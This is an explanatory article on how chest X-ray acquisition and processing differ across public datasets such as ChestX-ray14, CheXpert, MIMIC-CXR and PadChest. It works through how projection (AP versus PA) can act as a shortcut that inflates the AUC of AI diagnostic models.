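# Uneven image quality in public chest X-ray datasets and the reliability of AI diagnosis

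## How chest X-rays are taken and how AI readings of them are scored

A chest X-ray is a picture of the lungs, heart, ribs and diaphragm, made by sending a brief pulse of X-rays through the chest onto a detector. Healthy lung looks dark because air lets most of the beam through, while bone, blood and fluid absorb more of it and look white. Doctors use the picture to look for pneumonia, fluid or free air around a lung, an enlarged heart, tumours and misplaced tubes. Chest X-rays make up 40% of the 3.6 billion imaging studies done worldwide each year, according to *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* (Dasegowda, Kalra and colleagues, 2023).

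Several hospitals have published large collections of chest X-rays, which developers use to train and test AI systems. Image quality varies within these collections. Some images show outpatients who stood against the detector and took a deep breath, while others show unconscious intensive care patients with a plate pushed behind their backs. A poor image can hide disease from both human readers and AI systems. An image's appearance can also indicate how ill the patient was, so an AI system can score well without detecting the disease.

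### From the X-ray tube to the file

Acquisition means how an image was made, including the machine, beam direction, posture, exposure and processing. The *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Chest Radiography*, guidance from the American College of Radiology, the main professional body of US radiologists, describes how to image a patient who can walk into the radiology department. The patient stands with the X-ray source at least 72 inches (1.83 metres) from the detector, breathes in fully and holds still for an exposure of at most 40 milliseconds. The tube runs at 120 to 150 kilovolts, which gives a penetrating beam. A grid of thin metal strips in front of the detector absorbs many of the X-rays that scatter inside the body and would otherwise fog the image.

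Some detectors are phosphor plates that store the X-ray pattern until a laser reads it, and others read it electronically right away. Many machines also measure the radiation reaching the detector and stop the exposure when enough has arrived. This control can fail if the patient is off-centre or metal covers the sensor.

On film, a wrong exposure made the picture visibly too light or too dark. Digital systems rescale the brightness, so the American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM–SPR Practice Parameter for Digital Radiography* warns that brightness and contrast are a poor guide to exposure. Too little exposure now shows up mainly as noise, a random grain caused by too few X-rays per pixel. To detect it, machines report an exposure index, and a deviation index compares this with the target for the view. The deviation index is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the exposure index divided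 by the target, so +3 means about double the intended exposure and −3 about half. Targets differ between systems, so images from two machines can have the same deviation index but different amounts of noise.

Software then processes the detector's raw values in two stages. The first corrects for dead pixels and uneven sensitivity, and usually takes the logarithm of the signal, so that a structure absorbing a given fraction of the beam changes the value by the same amount however strong the beam was. The second produces the image the radiologist reads. It finds the range of values that belongs to the body, stretches the contrast, sharpens edges, suppresses noise and masks the border outside the beam. Its settings depend on the body part, view and patient size that the radiographer selected, and sometimes on local radiologists' preferences. If the software misjudges the range, the whole image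 will be washed out or too dark.

The result goes into a DICOM file, the standard hospital image file, which keeps the full grey scale and a record of the acquisition. DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2022) separates images "for processing" from images "for presentation", as does the 2026 edition. The standard deliberately doesn't specify what a manufacturer does between the two, and manufacturers are expected to record the specifics in private fields. The American College of Radiology wants the file's header to include voltage, current, exposure time, distance, exposure index and the processing algorithm. It also wants the file to include a table that maps stored values to grey levels on the screen. Software that ignores this table will produce a different picture from the one the radiologist saw. X-rays of the same chest from two hospitals can therefore look quite different because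 of how the images were processed or displayed.

### Standing, sitting and lying down

A patient who can stand gets a PA (posterior-anterior) image, in which the beam passes from back to front and the chest is against the detector. A standard examination also includes a lateral image, taken from the side. An adult who cannot stand usually gets an AP (anterior-posterior) image, in which the beam passes from front to back and the detector is behind the patient. Radiologists call the direction of the beam the projection.

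A portable image is taken at the bedside with a mobile machine and is almost always AP. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography* reserves it largely for people who are critically ill, on life support or impossible to move. The X-ray source may be as close as 40 inches. Without a grid, the voltage drops to 70–100 kilovolts. Exposures of 100 milliseconds are acceptable, which gives movement more time to blur the image. Many of these patients are supine (flat on their backs). King's College London's teaching page *radiographic views* lists ventilated patients and babies as the usual cases for supine imaging.

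The most familiar change is in the apparent size of the heart, which lies towards the front of the chest. X-rays spread out from a point, so an object's shadow grows as the object moves away from the detector. The enlargement equals the source-to-detector distance divided by the source-to-object distance. For example, a heart 12 cm wide might lie 8 cm from the detector in a PA image and 16 cm from it in an AP image. With the source 72 inches from the detector, its shadow would measure about 12.5 cm in the PA image and 13.1 cm in the AP image. With the source at 40 inches, the AP shadow would measure about 14.2 cm.

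Radiology Masterclass' *Chest X-ray Quality*, an online tutorial, shows AP and PA images of the same patient. The heart is well within the normal range on the PA image, but on the AP image it takes up about half the width of the chest, which would be borderline enlargement on a PA image. The tutorial's rule of thumb is never to call a heart enlarged on an AP image, although a heart that looks normal on one is normal. The shoulder blades also lie across the lungs on the AP image, whereas for a PA image the patient wraps their arms around the detector or puts their hands on their hips, which moves the shoulder blades clear of the lungs.

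Ill patients often cannot take or hold a deep breath. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* (Khan, Al-Jahdali and colleagues, 2009) shows two images of one patient taken a few minutes apart. The centre of the chest looks wide and the lung bases look cloudy after a shallow breath, but everything looks normal after a good one. Lying flat also diverts blood to the tops of the lungs, which is a normal finding on a supine image but an abnormal one on a PA image.

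Fluid and air around the lung also move with posture. In a standing patient, free fluid sinks and blunts the sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm. In a supine patient, it spreads out behind the lung and produces only a haze, which is hard to detect when both sides have it, according to *Comparative Interpretation of CT and Standard Radiography of the Pleura*. Free air (a pneumothorax) rises to the top of the chest when the patient is upright and leaves a thin visible line along the lung's edge. When the patient is supine, it gathers at the front near the heart and under the lung, where small and even moderate collections are easily missed, according to *Occult pneumothorax, revisited*.

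### Checking image quality

Image quality here means how well an image allows a diagnosis, and a radiographer judges it by inspiration, rotation, coverage, exposure, sharpness and noise.

Readers judge how fully a patient has inhaled by counting the ribs visible above the diaphragm. Sobetwa, Griffith-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of technical factors on the chest radiographic findings in COVID-19*, counted the front ends of the ribs above the right half of the diaphragm: six was optimal, five satisfactory, four suboptimal and three markedly poor. Others count the backs of the ribs, which sit higher, so the same breath gives a larger number. *Technical Quality and Diagnostic Impact of Chest X-rays in Tuberculosis Screening* failed any image with fewer than nine. The University of Missouri System's *Thorax and Abdomen* accepts eight or nine for supine bedside images, because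 less inspiration is expected. A published rate of "adequate inspiration" therefore means little unless one knows whether readers counted the fronts or backs of the ribs and how the patient was positioned.

The radiographer checks for rotation by comparing the gaps between the inner end of each collarbone and the bony spine of the vertebra between them. Equal gaps mean the patient faced the detector squarely. If the patient was turned, one lung looks darker than the other, and the heart can look larger or smaller than it is. Coverage is complete when the image includes the top and lower outer corner of each lung. Dasegowda and colleagues note that a clipped lung top can hide free air or an apical pneumonia.

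Sobetwa and colleagues judged exposure by eye. They called an image well penetrated if the spine was visible behind the heart but the gaps between the vertebrae were not, underexposed if the spine was not visible, and overexposed if the gaps were distinct. In a digital image, processing also affects how visible these features are, so the exposure index is better evidence of how much radiation reached the detector. Noise looks like grain and is easiest to see in the dense regions behind the heart and below the diaphragm, where the fewest X-rays get through. Sharpness can be judged from the edges of the diaphragm, heart and vessels, which movement blurs.

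### From image to score

A chest X-ray classifier is usually a neural network that takes the image as a grid of numbers and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each finding. Developers train it on images with known labels. For an image with label y (1 for present, 0 for absent) and score p, a common penalty is −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), which is small when the score is close to the label and large when it is close to the opposite value. Training adjusts the network's internal weights over many passes to reduce the total penalty. Any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the label will lower the penalty, even if it has nothing to do with the lungs.

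Developers usually label the images by running a program over the radiologists' written reports, because there are too many images for people to reread. A simple program searches for words such as "effusion", checks for a nearby "no" or "without" and for hedges such as "may represent", and records each finding as present, absent, uncertain or unmentioned. Developers then decide how to treat the uncertain findings, and usually count unmentioned ones as absent. This can mislabel images, because a radiologist confirming the position of a breathing tube may not mention an effusion that the ward staff already know about.

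Reports also draw on information outside the single frontal image, so a label can record something that image does not show. The American College of Radiology asks for symptoms or relevant history on the request form and wants radiologists to compare the image with earlier examinations. Labels based on laboratory tests avoid the wording problem, but they too can record disease that the image does not show. Of the 100 patients with a positive COVID-19 test whom Sobetwa and colleagues studied, 14 had no visible opacity in the lungs.

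An AI system reports a finding when its score is above a chosen threshold. Comparing these yes-or-no answers with the labels gives four counts. The counts below come from a radiologist who looked for free air on supine X-rays of pigs in *A Porcine Pneumothorax Model for Teaching Ultrasound Diagnostics*, but the arithmetic is the same for an AI system. Each half of a chest counts as one case.

| | Reported as free air | Reported as clear | Total |
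|---|---|---|---|
| Free air present | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| No free air | 3 | 15 | 18 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the finding that the reader flags, here 12 of 18, or 67%. Specificity is the share of cases without the finding that the reader leaves unflagged, here 15 of 18, or 83%. Both figures are imprecise because there are so few cases, and the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 41% to 86%. The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how common the finding is. Half of these cases had free air, and 12 of 15 flags were correct. If only one case in twenty had free air, about one flag in six would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

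Moving the threshold trades sensitivity against specificity. The AUC (area under the curve that plots this trade-off) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it. If three images with the finding score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the image with the finding scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs. The AUC is therefore 7/9, or 0.78, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

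AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a serious failure. If a new X-ray machine halved all six scores, the AUC would still be 0.78, but a hospital using a threshold of 0.5 would get no flags. An evaluation that reports only AUC therefore doesn't show how well the system works at the threshold doctors would use.

Some newer systems answer in words. *CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026) shows several of them answering questions about rib counts and heart size. Researchers can still count such a system's right and wrong answers, but they can't calculate an ordinary AUC without a score for ranking the images.

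### Hidden disease and revealing acquisition

Poor image quality can hide disease. In the pig study, the radiologist missed a third of the collapsed lungs on supine images, while CT scans found every one. An AI system reading the same images lacks the same information, so it should be less accurate on poor images than on good ones.

Measured accuracy rises, however, when the way an image was taken gives away its likely label. Aslani, Lilaonitkul and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* that a PA image suggests a healthier patient than an AP image does. Radiographers also often print "AP", "sitting" or "supine" in the corner of the image. Projection is then a confounder, a factor linked to both the image's appearance and the diagnosis, so a model can use it as if it were a sign of disease. The printed text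 is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in a dataset without being a sign of the disease.

A program can score well above chance using only the projection. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, 400 are AP and 600 are PA, and pneumonia appears in half of the AP images but only a tenth of the PA images. If the program scores every AP image 1 and every PA image 0, it flags 200 of the 260 images with pneumonia, a sensitivity of 77%, and clears 540 of the 740 without it, a specificity of 73%. Its AUC is 0.75, counting ties as half, but only 0.5 on the AP images alone. In public data, *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* found several abnormalities recorded more often on AP images.

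The effects of a shallow breath and of pneumonia can be hard to tell apart on an X-ray. In one zone of the left mid-lung, Sobetwa and colleagues measured an average opacity of 77% in patients with three ribs visible and 13% in patients with six. A lung looks whiter when a shallow breath leaves it less expanded. But patients with worse pneumonia also breathe less deeply, and the study had only one image per patient, so it cannot show how much of the difference is due to disease.

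Hospitals in different countries may take the same X-ray view for different reasons. Aslani and colleagues note that US hospitals routinely take a lateral image alongside the frontal one, whereas British hospitals rarely do so in acute care and often take one to check a suspected lesion. A model trained on British data could therefore give images high scores simply because they are lateral, and would then raise false alarms in the United States.

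## Checking what a public dataset contains

Before running any model on a dataset, an evaluator should count the images of each view, read any surviving acquisition records and work out how the publisher processed the files. The dataset's name is not enough to identify the files, since "CheXpert" can mean full-size JPEGs, small JPEGs or DICOM files. Published tables also disagree about how many images several of the best-known collections hold.

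### Seven common datasets

In *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten AI models on seven public datasets widely used in this field. Four of the datasets each come from a single hospital, VinDr-CXR comes from two hospitals, and the Indiana collection (also called IU X-ray or Open-I) comes from two hospital systems. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) is a US repository that pools images from many institutions and was built for COVID-19 research. A dash in the table marks missing information that the evaluator would have to get from the files or the dataset's owners.

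| Dataset | Hospital and years | Images | Frontal images | AP or portable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, US, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | All | — |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, US, 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 191,010 | — |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, US, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 253,714 or 243,334 | 33% of all images portable |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Spain, 2009–2017 | 160,868 | About 115,500 before exclusions | 17% of frontal images AP |
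| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Vietnam, 2018–2020 | 18,000 | All | None |
| Indiana | Two hospital systems, US | 7,470 | — | — |
| MIDRC | Many institutions, US | Still growing | — | — |

ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert include a view label for each image, so counting the missing shares takes a few minutes. Filling in other cells takes more care.

Published counts of the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR differ. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, list 253,714 across the training, validation and test sets, while Xu and colleagues count 243,334. Perhaps Xu and colleagues kept only images marked AP or PA. An evaluation should state its rule for selecting frontal images, because the roughly ten thousand images left out of the lower count may well be the ones with the poorest records.

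The share of portable images in MIMIC-CXR is also easy to misread. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the original DICOM files, reports that 126,292 images, or 33%, came from examinations named "portable AP". A portable examination usually produces one frontal image and no lateral, so portable images probably make up about half of the frontal images. The examination name doesn't prove the projection either, since a patient sent for PA and lateral images may turn out to be too weak to stand. Johnson and colleagues used emergency department visits only to choose the patients, then included every chest X-ray those patients had at the hospital during a six-year period, so the dataset is broader than the common description of it as emergency department data suggests.

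*PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) lists 96,010 PA images and 19,513 AP images. Its projection categories add up to 167,552 images, more than the final dataset contains, so the researchers probably counted before removing unsuitable images.

The Indiana collection began with 8,121 images and 3,996 reports, and *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)* gives the final size as 7,470 images and 3,955 reports. Some overviews still list the larger number. *Improved Semantic Segmentation of Tuberculosis—Consistent Findings in Chest X-rays* counts 4,104 of the images as PA, which is more than one per report, so either some patients had two frontal images or some lateral images were counted as PA by mistake.

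MIDRC has no fixed size. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2022) announced that MIDRC had released over 100,000 imaging studies by December 2022. Xu and colleagues used 6,676 of its images. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) lists it as having 131,351 X-rays from 131,351 patients, which suggests that one count was used in place of the other. Anyone using MIDRC should record the download date and search filters, because nobody can reconstruct the test set without them. The filters can also change the mix of patients substantially. MIDRC's first public challenge, for example, used only frontal portable images (MIDRC, 2023).

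### Which acquisition records survive

Publishers must remove patients' names and other identifying details from DICOM headers, and they differ in how much else they remove.

| Dataset | Format | Grey levels | Size in pixels | Acquisition records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | PNG | 256 | 1,024 × 1,024 | View |
| CheXpert | JPEG | 256 | Mean 2,828 × 2,320; small version about 390 × 320 | View, but no machine |
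| CheXpert Plus | DICOM and PNG | See header | See header | Up to 47 fields |
| MIMIC-CXR | DICOM or JPEG | 4,096 or 256 | Mean 2,500 × 3,056 | View, examination name, other technical fields |
| PadChest | PNG | Check the files | Mean 2,254 × 2,299 | View, manufacturer, exposure, window |
| VinDr-CXR | DICOM | See header | Median 2,788 × 2,446 in training set | Pixel spacing, bit depth, window |
| Indiana | DICOM or PNG | Varies | — | — |
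| MIDRC | DICOM | See header | See header | See header |

*Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021) describes the original version of CheXpert, which gives the patient's age and sex and the view but not the X-ray machine. Researchers therefore could not check whether a model did worse on one manufacturer's images. In 2024, Chambon and colleagues released DICOM versions of nearly all the same images, with fields for manufacturer, tube voltage, exposure time, exposure index and target exposure index. Images have up to 47 fields, but some have fewer, so the evaluator should count how often each field is filled in before planning an analysis around it.

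In *VinDr-CXR*, Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2022) name eight manufacturers whose machines produced the images in the VinDr-CXR dataset. But the list of retained DICOM fields in the preprint, *VinDr-CXR (2020)*, includes neither manufacturer nor exposure, so users can't tell which machine made which image.

Public datasets may also omit the real dates. In MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues shifted each patient's dates by a different amount, to between 2100 and 2200. Researchers can still put a patient's images in order, but they can't compare the hospital's 2011 images with its 2016 images.

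PadChest's documentation leaves the bit depth of its images unclear. Hryniewska, Szatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Checklist for Responsible Deep Learning Modeling of Medical Images*, list the images as 8-bit, but a PNG file can hold 16 bits per pixel, and software set to the wrong bit depth may display or scale the image badly. The quickest way to check is to open a few files and look at the largest pixel value.

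### From DICOM to PNG or JPEG

Ordinary image software can open PNG and JPEG files, which take up less space than uncompressed DICOM files. According to *ISLE (2023)*, MIMIC-CXR occupies 4.6 terabytes as uncompressed DICOM and 558 gigabytes as JPEG. Converting DICOM files to PNG or JPEG takes up to six steps.

The first is to choose which stored values become black and which become white. A DICOM file often includes a recommended window, given as a centre c and a width w. Software turns values below c − w/2 black and values above c + w/2 white, and maps a value x between these limits to a grey level of about 255 × (x − c + w/2)/w. Some files contain several windows. *A Disease Labeler for Chinese Chest X-Ray Report Generation (2024)* describes a hospital dataset whose makers used the first one.

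Scaling the whole range of values instead of using the window lets a single bright object affect the entire image. Suppose the chest occupies values from 1,000 to 2,000 in a file that runs from 0 to 4,095, and a radiographer's marker letter has the value 4,095. Scaling the whole range leaves the chest with only about 62 grey levels. A window with centre 1,500 and width 1,000 would give the chest all 256 levels but would clip values outside that range.

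The next check is for inverted images. The lowest pixel value means white in some DICOM files (marked MONOCHROME1 in the header) and black in others (MONOCHROME2). Software that ignores this header field will show some images as negatives, with white lungs and dark bones.

Many converters then apply histogram equalisation, which spreads the pixels as evenly as possible across the available grey levels. Roughly, a pixel's new value is 255 times the share of pixels in the image that are as dark or darker. This raises contrast, but it also makes the grey of the lung depend on what else is in the frame. If 30% of the pixels are as dark as a patch of lung or darker, the patch gets a value of about 77. If the radiographer opens the beam wider and the extra dark air beside the patient raises that share to 50%, the same patch gets a value of about 128.

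The fourth step is the reduction to 8 bits. According to *WindowNet (2023)*, the MIMIC-CXR DICOM files have 12-bit grey values, which allow 4,096 levels. An 8-bit image allows 256, so every sixteen adjacent levels become one. That should matter little where noise already shifts neighbouring pixels by more than sixteen levels. It could matter for a faint, smooth difference in density, which a radiologist at a workstation can bring out by narrowing the window, but not once the levels have merged. Equalising the image afterwards spreads the remaining levels apart but can't separate those that have merged, so the order of the steps also matters.

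Resizing loses far more detail. On a detector 43 cm wide, a 224-pixel image has pixels about 1.9 mm wide, so a 6 mm nodule spans about three pixels and covers about eight in total. At 1,024 pixels, each pixel is about 0.42 mm wide, and the same nodule spans about fourteen and covers about 160. PadChest's original spacing averages 0.16 mm, so the nodule is about 38 pixels wide. Many evaluations shrink the images again before passing them to the model, so the published files may have a much higher resolution than the images the model received. *WindowNet*, for example, uses MIMIC-CXR because it has the full range of grey levels, but reduces every image to 224 × 224 pixels.

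Resizing can also change shapes. If software squeezes a 3,000 × 2,000 image into a square without padding it, the long side shrinks 1.5 times as much as the short side. This changes angles and outlines, but not the ratio of heart width to chest width, because both are measured in the same direction.

The last step is compression. JPEG divides the image into small blocks and stores the fine detail in each block only approximately. PNG keeps every pixel value it receives but, like JPEG, cannot restore information that earlier steps removed.

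The four datasets below went through these steps in quite different ways. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes the conversion for the first version of ChestX-ray14, and Chambon and colleagues published the script that produced CheXpert's JPEGs.

| Step | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert JPEG | MIMIC-CXR-JPG | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey range | Default window in header | Zero to maximum | Minimum to maximum | Window in header, if present |
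| MONOCHROME1 images | — | Inverted | Inverted | Excluded |
| Equalisation | — | Yes | Yes | — |
| Resizing | To 1,024 × 1,024 | None in large version | None | None |
| Saved as | PNG | JPEG | JPEG, quality 95 | PNG |

A dataset's documentation can describe its files incorrectly. In the MIMIC-CXR-JPG paper, Johnson and colleagues mention 12-bit JPEGs in the introduction, but the method they describe produces 8-bit ones. They also write that they inverted images so that air appears white, the reverse of the normal display. Looking at twenty images would resolve this faster than rereading the paper.

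Bustos and colleagues dropped 5,652 images from PadChest because the photometric interpretation field was set to MONOCHROME1 or missing. If certain machines produced files like these, the dataset now underrepresents those machines.

VinDr-CXR comes as DICOM files, so each research group converts the images itself. *Collaborative Training of Medical Artificial Intelligence Models with non-uniform Labels (2022)* checked the images for inversion, resized them to 512 × 512 pixels and equalised them. Another group might apply the DICOM window and skip the equalisation. Two published results on "VinDr-CXR" can therefore be based on rather different images, so evaluators should publish their conversion code.

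A DICOM extension does not guarantee that a file contains the original image. *Improved Semantic Segmentation* describes a pneumonia dataset that the RSNA made from part of ChestX-ray14. Its images are DICOM files, but they measure 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the same as the PNGs in ChestX-ray14.

### Going through the files

Metadata is the easiest thing to check, so the evaluator starts there. They tabulate view, manufacturer, image size, bit depth, age and year, and count the missing values, separately for the training and test sets. Images with extreme values are worth opening by hand. PadChest, for example, has images as narrow as 20 pixels, which can't be usable chest X-rays.

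Comparing a dataset's official splits can reveal unexpected differences. Nguyen and colleagues chose the VinDr-CXR images at random from their filtered pool, yet where age is known, the median is 44 years in the training set and 32 in the test set. Test results therefore apply to a younger group than the one the model learned from. Aortic enlargement also appears in 16% of training images but 7% of test images. Some of that difference could come from labelling, since a panel of five radiologists agreed on the test labels, while three radiologists working separately labelled the training images.

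The number of images per patient also matters. Garbin and colleagues found that about 15% of CheXpert's patients account for half of its training images, and 315 patients have more than 30 images each. Half a dataset can therefore reflect the anatomy, pacemakers and tubes of a fairly small group of patients.

The evaluator should also find out where each metadata value came from. In PadChest, 20,367 images had no projection in the DICOM header, so Bustos and colleagues used a neural network to assign one. The network chose only between PA and lateral, so any AP image among them is now labeled PA. The MethodProjection field identifies these images. Anyone comparing AP with PA images in PadChest should exclude them or have someone check their projection by eye.

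The second step is to confirm the projection from the images themselves. The position of the shoulder blades can help identify it, and Bustos and colleagues add that a PA image shows air in the stomach. Text in the corner may also identify the projection. Reading every image is rarely practical, but a reader can check a random sample from each labelled view. If 300 images contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because the upper 95% limit is about three divided by the sample size when no errors are found. A classifier can then search the rest for likely mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues used one to remove lateral images, children's X-rays and images of other body parts that had been included because of wrong DICOM tags. Ten people then looked through the remaining images and found some that the classifier had missed.

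The same pass should catch damaged and unusual images. For *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, researchers downloaded all 64,373 chest X-rays that MIDRC held in November 2022 and picked out odd ones by hand. They set a limit of 250 images per category and reached it in four: inverted images, images with edge filtering, images in which software had hidden the ribs, and images with at least half a lung missing. Those four counts are therefore minimums and can't be turned into rates. The researchers also found 23 images in which the head was not at the top and 13 with no anatomy.

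Inverted images are easy to find automatically because they correlate negatively with the average image of the same view. Cropped images are harder to find. Johnson and colleagues note that MIMIC-CXR includes images with missing anatomy, images cropped by the X-ray machine's software, and images with black boxes where an algorithm covered possible patient details. The algorithm was designed to leave other text in place, and reviewers found labels such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit), a strong hint about how ill the patient was. A field in the DICOM header records whether the algorithm detected text, so an evaluator can at least separate images with lettering from images without it.

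Comparing file checksums finds exact duplicates. Shrinking every image to a thumbnail and looking for near-identical pairs can find copies that were resized or saved again. Overlap between datasets is a more serious risk. If a model is trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on the RSNA pneumonia images, some of the test images may also have been in its training data. Dividing one patient's images between the training and evaluation sets can cause a milder version of the same problem. VinDr-CXR has no patient identifiers, so users cannot check a new split for this. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* therefore kept the official split and did not carve out a validation set.

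The last check is to compare intensity histograms, which count how many pixels have each grey value, across hospitals, machines, views and years. *Debiasing pipeline improves deep learning model generalization (2022)* shows X-rays from two lung nodule datasets, LIDC and JSRT, that anyone could tell apart by brightness and contrast. Equalisation removed that difference. This is useful for training, but the check is almost useless for images that are already equalised, such as the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR JPEGs, because equalisation makes their histograms match. Those images can still differ in sharpness, noise, borders and lettering, and the DICOM versions are better for comparing brightness.

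Imaging at a single hospital can also change over time. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* describes 215,381 AP images from intensive care patients in Aachen, Germany, taken between 2010 and 2023. The hospital used film until 2016 and then switched to digital detectors, so pooling all fourteen years would mix two imaging technologies.

### Collections assembled from mixed sources

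All these checks matter more for small collections assembled from several sources. Many such collections appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hryniewska and colleagues, a team of radiologists and machine learning researchers, reviewed 25 early studies of AI systems for detecting COVID-19 and traced the images they used. The collections had a median of 250 COVID-19 images. Most images were 8-bit PNG or JPEG files, typically with a JPEG quality setting of 75, and some were copied from published papers. One study's X-ray dataset also contained CT scans. Seven of the sources had no metadata, and several did not label images as AP or PA.

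Several of the studies used a collection of pneumonia and normal X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou, China. All the patients were children aged one to five, and all the images were AP. If a developer adds COVID-19 images from adults, a model can separate the groups by bone size. It can also separate them by compression if the COVID-19 images are JPEGs and the normal ones are not. Converting all the images to PNG doesn't remove the marks that JPEG compression has already left in them.

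Repackaging makes such problems hard to see. COVID-Net, a popular source, combines five other datasets, and some studies cite it without naming the originals. Another collection in the review consists of altered copies of existing images, so versions of one X-ray could end up in both the training and test sets. The Guangzhou images also seem to circulate in more than one version, since the review lists a second collection of similar size and make-up from the same US university.

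An evaluator of a mixed collection should first make a table counting the images of each diagnosis from each original source. If every source supplies only one diagnosis, no analysis can separate the disease from the source of the image. The evaluator should then reject the collection as a test set, however many images it has.

Small collections can avoid this flaw. Hryniewska and colleagues also list one from the Hospital Universitario San Cecilio in Spain, with 426 images from patients who tested positive for COVID-19 and 426 from patients without it. All are PA images in the same format from the same type of equipment. This removes the most obvious shortcuts, but it also means the collection can't be used to test a model on patients too ill to stand.

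## Measuring how projection and diagnosis are linked in the data

Once the view labels are reliable, an evaluator can measure how well projection alone predicts each finding, using a table of counts without image analysis. ChestX-ray14 is a good example because several research groups have published its counts.

### How often each finding appears on AP images

*Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues, 2018) counts 44,810 AP and 67,310 PA images in ChestX-ray14, so 40% are AP. If projection had no link to diagnosis, about 40% of the images with each finding would also be AP. *Addressing Chest Radiograph Projection Bias in Deep Classification Models* (Pereira, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reports the AP share for each of the 14 labels, which ranges from 88% for edema (fluid in the lung tissue) to 15% for hernia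 (usually part of the stomach pushed up through the diaphragm).

The table combines these shares with Baltruschat and colleagues' counts of the images that have each finding. The last column gives the AUC of a neural network they trained on the images alone. The two columns before it are calculated from the counts. Consolidation means that fluid or pus has replaced the air in part of the lung, infiltration is a loose term for a hazy patch, and atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung.

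| Finding | Images with it | AP share with it | AP share without it | AUC from projection alone | AUC of image network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 2,303 | 88% | 39% | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Consolidation | 4,667 | 67% | 39% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia | 1,431 | 56% | 40% | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Infiltration | 19,894 | 53% | 37% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Effusion | 13,317 | 51% | 39% | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Atelectasis | 11,559 | 50% | 39% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
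| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 2,776 | 44% | 40% | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Emphysema | 2,516 | 40% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Mass | 5,782 | 38% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Pneumothorax | 5,302 | 36% | 40% | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Nodule | 6,331 | 34% | 40% | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Pleural thickening | 3,385 | 29% | 40% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 1,686 | 16% | 40% | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Hernia | 227 | 15% | 40% | 0.63 | 0.88 |

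Edema appears in about 4.5% of AP images and 0.4% of PA images. Even so, about 47% of AP images have the label "No Finding", compared with 58% of PA images.

### The AUC of a rule that uses only the projection

Take again the program that scores every AP image 1 and every PA image 0. Its sensitivity is the AP share among images with the finding. Its specificity is one minus the AP share among images without it. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that the AUC of any such yes-or-no score is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, if ties count as half. This gives

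AUC = 0.5 + (AP share with the finding − AP share without it) / 2.

About 2,027 of the 2,303 images with edema (88%) are AP, which leaves 42,783 AP images among the 109,817 without edema (39%). Predicting edema from projection alone therefore gives an AUC of about 0.5 + (0.88 − 0.39)/2 = 0.745. For consolidation, the AUC is about 0.5 + (0.67 − 0.39)/2 = 0.64.

The formula can be checked by counting pairs, each made up of one randomly drawn image with edema and one without. In 53.7% of pairs, the edema image is AP and the other is PA, so the program ranks them correctly. In 4.7%, the projections are reversed and the program ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 41.6%, both images have the same projection, so the program has to guess and is right half the time. It therefore ranks 53.7% plus half of 41.6%, or 74.5%, of pairs correctly.

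The findings from mass to hernia in the table appear in a smaller share of AP images than of PA images, so the program does better if it scores PA images higher. A neural network would learn during training which projection to score higher for each finding. The same calculation works for any attribute with two values, such as which of two hospitals took the image.

Software can get the AUC wrong. If it counts ties as losses, the AUC becomes sensitivity times specificity, which is only 0.54 for edema. Muschelli ran two commands in Stata, a statistics package, on the same small dataset and got 0.60 and 0.36. An evaluator can avoid this problem by averaging sensitivity and specificity directly.

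### Why this is the baseline for a model's AUC

The usual baseline for an AUC is 0.5, the result of guessing, which is too low when a model can detect the projection from the image. Models do this almost perfectly. Baltruschat and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict the projection from the features their network had learned for diagnosis, and it reached an AUC of 0.998. *Deep Feature Learning from a Hospital-Scale Chest X-ray Dataset* (2019) reports the same figure. A network trained on ChestX-ray14 could therefore score 0.745 on edema from the projection alone.

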